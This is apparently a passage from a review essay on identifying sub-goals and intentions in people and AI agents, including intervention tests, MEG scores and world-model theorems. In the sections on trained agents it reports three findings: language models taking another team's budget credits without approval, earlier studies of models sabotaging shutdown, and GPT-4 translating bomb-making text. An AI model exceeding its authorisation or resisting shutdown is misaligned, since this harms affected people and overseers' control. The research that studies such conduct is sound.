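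Li and McClelland were less successful in finding explicit sub-goals. One type of network could fill in the states on a path in any order, so its first choice might count as its sub-goal. Unlike people, it tended to fill in states with low betweenness at the beginning or end and those with high betweenness in the middle. Li and McClelland also point out that betweenness cannot fully explain people's choices, because Tomov and colleagues found that people prefer some sub-goals even on graphs where all states are equally central.

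Correa and colleagues did not include the information measures. People in their experiment moved more slowly at the states they later called sub-goals, which could favour those measures because people might slow down where they need new information about their goal. But people would also slow down if they put off part of their planning until they reached a sub-goal, and the researchers had not designed the experiment to study response times.

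Some sub-goals that save information are not on a shortest path. Archer and colleagues, who present their account as complementary to the planning-cost theory, give the example of "aiming off", a mountaineering technique for poor visibility. A walker looking for a bridge in fog might head for a point on the stream well to the left of it, and then know to turn right at the water. This journey adds nothing to that point's betweenness, because the route through it is not the shortest.

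### Gaze, chance and learning speed

*Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* (Gordon, Chuang and Pezzulo, 2026) measured where people look while they plan. In virtual reality, 34 people had 15 seconds to study a map before they steered a boat through it. Each map had two goals hidden among three or six possible locations. The researchers compared people's gaze patterns with ten ways of scoring the map's squares, using a distance that is lower when two patterns are more alike.

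The measure with the closest match, at 16.5, rated each square by how much blocking or unblocking it and its neighbours would change the distance to the goals across the whole map. Such squares are often narrow openings or possible shortcuts. The next closest, at 17.5, weighted squares on the shortest paths by how many possible goal locations a person could see from them. The possible goal locations alone were a weaker match, at 25.8. People therefore seem to look at bottlenecks and at places where they would learn something. The best performers were also quicker to look at the area from which they could work out where both goals were.

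This is evidence for both families of measures, but not for one over the other. Gordon and colleagues did not test betweenness or goal information as defined in earlier sections, and the information in their task is about where the goals are, not which goal the agent has. People may also look at a square because it is an obstacle rather than because they intend to go there.

Correa and colleagues' graphs also left out chance. This may not matter for definitions based on states that an agent must pass through. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) proves that a state is a bottleneck in an environment with chance exactly when it is a bottleneck in a simplified version where the agent can choose which possible outcome occurs. The proof does not extend to measures that count short routes or search steps, because those depend on how likely each outcome is. *Subgoal Discovery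 Using a Free Energy Paradigm and State Aggregations* (2024) adds that when a method learns the graph from experience, the graph itself may be inaccurate if the environment is very unpredictable.

Sub-goals can also be judged by how quickly they help a robot learn, which may matter more to an engineer than whether they match people's choices. The obvious sub-goals can do badly by that standard. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), an algorithm given the doorways and the final goal as sub-goals took about twice as long to settle on a solution as it did when it set its own, and its paths were about ten steps longer. The paper's explanation is that with fixed sub-goals the algorithm no longer considered different options in the same state. If so, fixing the sub-goals by hand limited what this algorithm could learn, and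 doorways may still be good places for sub-goals.

### A test that would separate the accounts

A random sample of graphs is a fair way to compare theories overall, but it is an inefficient way to separate theories that usually agree. It would be better to choose tasks for which they disagree. The two-room graph already provides some. Suppose that every journey starts at L1 or L2 and ends at R1 or R2, with all four journeys equally likely. The three states in the middle then have these scores:

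| Measure | LM | D | RM | No sub-goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | 4 | 4 | 4 | – |
| New goal information, in bits | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Search steps, iterative deepening | 20 | 15.5 | 18 | 25 |
| Search steps, breadth-first | 9 | 9.5 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Moves in a random walk | 26.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 |

People who save search effort with something like iterative deepening should choose D. People who plan only when they need new information about their goal should choose RM, and people who follow betweenness should have no preference among the three. With breadth-first search, having no sub-goal is best. An experimenter would need to hide the shape of the building, as Correa and colleagues did with their circle of icons, because a picture of a doorway might attract people for other reasons.

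Two changes would make the test stronger. The first is to make R1 the goal nine times out of ten, which would lower the goal information at RM to 0.47 bits and leave every other score unchanged. The second is to let participants mark the states they have already considered, because having to remember those states is the main drawback of breadth-first search. The planning-cost theory predicts that people who switched to breadth-first search would set fewer sub-goals, but betweenness and goal information would not change.

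## Whether behaviour alone can show what an agent's sub-goals are

Suppose the doorway on the two-room graph is locked, its key is at L2, and two agents start at L1. Each gets a reward of 1 for reaching R1, which ends the task, and γ is 0.9. The second agent also values keys for their own sake, so it gets an extra 0.2 for picking one up. Both agents go to L2 and then through LM, D and RM to R1, so watching them do this task, however many times, wouldn't show which one values keys for their own sake.

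The two agents behave differently if someone unlocks the door beforehand. The first agent goes straight to R1, which yields 0.729, because fetching the key first would yield only 0.656. The second agent still goes to L2, because the extra reward raises the detour's yield to 0.856. But unlocking the door would not reveal a weaker preference for keys. If a key were worth only 0.05 to the second agent, the detour would yield 0.706, so that agent would also go straight to R1.

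Another intervention is to leave the door locked but give the agent the key at the start. This helps to identify a third agent, which goes to L2 out of habit whatever the situation:

| Agent | Door locked | Door already open | Door locked, key in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the key for the door | by way of L2 | straight to R1 | straight to R1 |
| Likes keys for themselves | by way of L2 | by way of L2 | straight to R1 |
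| Acts from habit | by way of L2 | by way of L2 | by way of L2 |

Giving the agent the key shows whether it goes to L2 to get the key. Unlocking the door shows whether it wants the key only to unlock the door. It takes both tests to show that the key is only a sub-goal.

### Behavioural intention

The subjective definition of intention requires knowing what the agent believes and values. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition that uses only behaviour. An agent behaviourally intends an outcome if it changes its policy once that outcome is guaranteed.

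They treat the agent as a function Γ that takes a causal model of the world and returns a policy. If M is the actual world and π = Γ(M) is the agent's policy there, the condition is

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y fixed in W)

Y and W mean the same as in the subjective definition and must again be as small as possible. Giving the agent the key fixes one variable, "has the key".

Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and subjective definitions agree under two assumptions. The first is that the agent is robustly optimal, meaning it adopts a policy with the highest expected utility after every intervention. The second is that it follows π instead of an alternative only if π is strictly better.

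The proof relies on the fact that guaranteeing what π would have caused anyway does not change the value of π. If the agent then switches to another policy, that policy must now be at least as good as π, which is the condition for subjective intention. Conversely, if the guarantee makes another policy better than π, an optimal agent must switch. The second assumption deals with ties. If a coffee robot's trips carried no penalty, it would do equally well whether it stayed put or fetched beans that were going to arrive anyway. Without the second assumption, it might keep making the trip, and its behaviour would not show that it had been making the trip to get the beans.

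The assumptions are hard to meet, because an agent that goes to L2 when the door is open may not have noticed that it is open. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the definition also applies to very simple systems. For example, a thermostat turns off the heating if something else keeps the room warm, so it behaviourally intends to warm the room.

### Tests on trained agents

Ward and colleagues applied the definition to earlier results from CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. In the usual version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. An agent trained on this version kept running to the end even when researchers put the coin in front of it, so getting the coin was not, on its own, its reason for running there. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end when a coin was nearby, which is evidence that it intended to get the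 coin. In principle, a full test would also check every larger set of outcomes that includes the coin, but Ward and colleagues say this is infeasible.

They also tested GPT-4, then a leading language model, by changing its prompts. In one game, they instructed it to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit and stopped hinting if the user had already said the word. If the user said "apple" instead, it kept trying. This control shows that GPT-4 was not just responding to the name of any fruit.

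In another version, the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 hinted at a fruit that monkeys like, and moved on to "banana" once the user had said "monkey". Without the extra rule, it had aimed directly at "banana", just as the first agent goes straight to R1 when the door is open. This is consistent with "monkey" being a sub-goal. But the instructions practically named the sub-goal and asked GPT-4 to reason towards its goal, so the case shows little about whether the test can find sub-goals that nobody has mentioned.

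In the most awkward case, a user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text into English, and it did so, although the text contained instructions for making an explosive. When the user added that they already knew how to make that explosive, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make it.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named the explosive, in which case the test gives the wrong answer. Alternatively, it may have understood the text from the start, and the extra sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. Teaching the user might then have been intentional. One control would be to name the explosive without saying that the user already knows how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the name would be enough to explain the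 change.

Later experiments have used more careful comparisons. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a grid version of the key problem. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent picked it up in only 17 per cent of runs. The door was therefore its main reason for fetching the key.

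The key still attracted the agent somewhat even when it was useless. With no door, 75 per cent of the agent's mistaken moves took it towards the key. In another grid with two equally short paths, one of which contained a useless key, the agent picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. Picking up the key added no steps there, so this test can detect a preference too weak to show in the first. But the prompt explained what the symbols for keys and doors meant, so the agent may have treated the key as part of the task, which is different from having a preference for it.

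Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested ten models on seven computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud service is running out of budget, and the agent can either request an extension or take credits from another team without approval. Models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, and two models accounted for 57 of those runs.

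Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, or about 33 runs in 210. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. This suggests that some models took the shortcut because they needed it for the task, although blocked agents may also explore more and so find the shortcut more often. The design includes a closer equivalent of unlocking the door. Two versions of each task permit the shortcut, but it is useful in only one of them. A model that takes the shortcut equally often in both is probably not taking it to complete the task.

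Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which language models sabotaged attempts to shut them down. Follow-up work found that ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to wording could explain much of that behaviour. As with the translation, a change of wording can alter both how a model interprets its task and which outcomes it can rely on.

### Scoring behaviour against a candidate goal

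Behavioural intention is a yes-or-no criterion. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better you can predict an agent's decisions by assuming it pursues a particular goal than by assuming it acts at random.

You first choose a utility function U to represent the goal. For each level of expected utility that an agent could reach, you find the policy that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible. When there is only one decision, this policy has the form

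π_β(d|s) = exp(β E[U|d,s]) / Z

where d is the decision, s is what the agent observes, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets how strongly the policy favours better decisions. The score uses the value of β that best predicts the agent's actual policy π:

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ (log π_β(d|s) − log 1/k) ]

The sum runs over the agent's decisions, and k is the number of options at each one.

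Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. Its score for wanting cheese is 0.28 bits. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always moves away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

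You can use the same method for a candidate sub-goal. On the two-room graph with the door open, let the agent have three options in every state: to move to a neighbour or, where there are only two neighbours, to stay put. It takes the shortest path from L1 to R1 in four moves. Its scores, in bits, are:

| Candidate goal | All four moves | First two moves only |
|---|---|---|
| Be at LM after the first move | 1.58 | 1.58 |
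| Be at D after the second move | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Be at RM after the third move | 4.75 | 3.17 |
| Be at R1 after the fourth move | 6.34 | 3.17 |

Over the whole journey, R1 scores highest because it explains all four moves, while D explains only the first two. If you score only those two moves, D and R1 tie. MacDermott and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the decisions can affect a target T only through a set of variables S, then

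MEG_T ≤ MEG_S

The first two moves can affect the agent's final position only through its position after the second move, so the position after the second move must score at least as high as the final position. MacDermott and colleagues call such intermediate variables "pseudo-terminal goals", because an agent that pursues them as means looks as if it wants them for their own sake.

A sub-goal can therefore get a high MEG score, but so can an outcome that isn't a sub-goal. If a coffee robot raises dust whenever it fetches beans, and otherwise stays put, fetching beans and raising dust both score 1 bit. The two key-collecting agents also get identical scores for every candidate goal while the door is locked, because they follow the same policy. Telling them apart requires unlocking the door. MacDermott and colleagues similarly suggest that observing how behaviour changes under interventions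 might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to future work.

### Whether the score describes the agent

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues, largely against MEG, that goal-directedness reflects only the fit of a model. One of its examples is a mouse in a grid without cheese. No strategy is better than any other, so wandering at random pursues cheese as well as any other policy. This isn't a serious problem for MEG, which gives every policy a score of zero in that case. The policies are equally goal-directed only in the sense that, by this measure, none of them is directed towards cheese at all.

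The objection about how precisely to describe a goal is more serious. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. On the two-room graph, "be at D after the second move" scores 3.17 bits, but "be at LM or D after the second move" scores 1.58 bits, although the agent does the same thing. MacDermott and colleagues found the same effect in an experiment where they widened a goal on a grid from one square to four and gave the agent the best policy for each version. The score fell as the goal became easier to reach.

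The paper also points out that MEG's causal diagrams model a single agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, each has to consider what the other will do, and the calculation can quickly become intractable.

MacDermott and colleagues had already answered part of this criticism in their original paper. They accept that the score depends heavily on the choice of variables, and say that MEG measures the "evidence" those variables provide about goal-directedness. An easy goal gets a low score because an agent could achieve it by accident. A low score may also just mean that the researchers chose the wrong variables.

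This defence is reasonable, but it implies that MEG depends on the modeller's choices. The criticism applies less to interventions. Once someone has unlocked the door, whether the agent goes to L2 is a fact about the agent, even if people disagree about how to describe its goal.

### What an agent must know to achieve long sequences of sub-goals

The translation case was hard to interpret partly because nobody knew what GPT-4 took the text to be. *General agents contain world models* proves that, under certain conditions, you can work out how an environment behaves from an agent's choices alone. The tester gives the agent goals that are either a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between such sequences, and watches what it does.

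The theorem has these conditions:

- **The environment:** it has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities don't change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- **The agent:** it observes the state fully and doesn't choose at random. For every goal with up to n sub-goals in a sequence, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

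The agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The proof uses goals that the agent can meet in either of two ways. Suppose the doorway sticks, so that a move from LM to D works 7 times in 10 and otherwise leaves the agent at LM. The agent can step to L1 first and then get through on at most k of its next ten tries, or step to L2 first and then get through on more than k. If k is 6, the chance of at most 6 successes is 0.35, so a good agent steps to L2. If k is 7, the chance of at most 7 is 0.62, so it steps to L1. From the switch at 7, the tester estimates the probability of getting through as 7/10. The agent never reports this probability, but its policy must reflect it for the agent to choose well.

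An agent that is competent on longer sequences of sub-goals must have a more accurate model. For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 for an agent that can handle 51 sub-goals in a row and at most 0.053 for one that can handle 201. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it keeps some fixed fraction of the best possible success rate on very long sequences. Rare events are an exception, because with 51 sub-goals the error for a transition that happens once in a thousand tries could be nearly seven times its actual probability. The paper also proves that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve on its next step, its policy gives no information about the transition probabilities.

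In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, a simplified version of the method recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random, provided δ is below 1/2, and to agents that see only part of the state. In the proof for partial observation, however, the best policy makes one informed choice at the start and then moves at random. Cifuentes notes that such an agent may achieve its goal without knowing it, and that the result might not hold if the agent also had to achieve its goal quickly.

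These theorems don't identify an agent's own sub-goals, because the tester supplies the sub-goals. They show that the agent's policy contains information about the environment, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. A list of transition probabilities can also leave out causal facts needed to test for intention. If a light comes on just as a door opens, the probabilities may not show whether the door controls the light or the light controls the door. Testing whether an agent switched on the light in order to open the door would require further experiments.

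### Agents with known sub-goals

According to Arghal and colleagues, behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent is optimal, observes its whole environment and generalises perfectly to new environments, and if the experimenter can design those environments. They doubt that language models meet these conditions, so they combined behavioural tests with probes of the model's activations. The probes revealed a rough map of the grid the agent was moving through, including its own position and the goal's, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with that map. Probing helps to distinguish a bad choice from a mistaken belief, since an agent may go the wrong way because its map puts the goal in the wrong place.

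But nobody knew independently what that agent's sub-goals were, so the study could not measure how often either kind of test gets them right. A better trial would use agents whose sub-goals are known from how they work. One program could plan to get the key only when it needs to open the door, another could value keys for themselves, and a third could follow a fixed route. Researchers who had not seen the code would then try to identify each agent's sub-goals, one group from its behaviour under interventions and another from its internal states. Counting missed sub-goals and false alarms would show how accurate each kind of test is.

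Training agents with different rewards would not guarantee the right answers. The first CoinRun agent was rewarded for getting the coin but learned to run to the end of the level. The trial would need to start with programs whose workings are fully understood before moving on to neural networks, perhaps ones with a known planning component built in.

The trial should also include a program that looks up its moves in a long table, covering the cases where the door is locked, the door is open, and the agent already has the key. With enough entries, this program would behave exactly like the planner in every test. Getting the key would count as its sub-goal under the behavioural tests, but an internal search would find no stored aim of getting it. Further testing could not settle whether such a program has a sub-goal, so the researchers would have to decide this before scoring the results.
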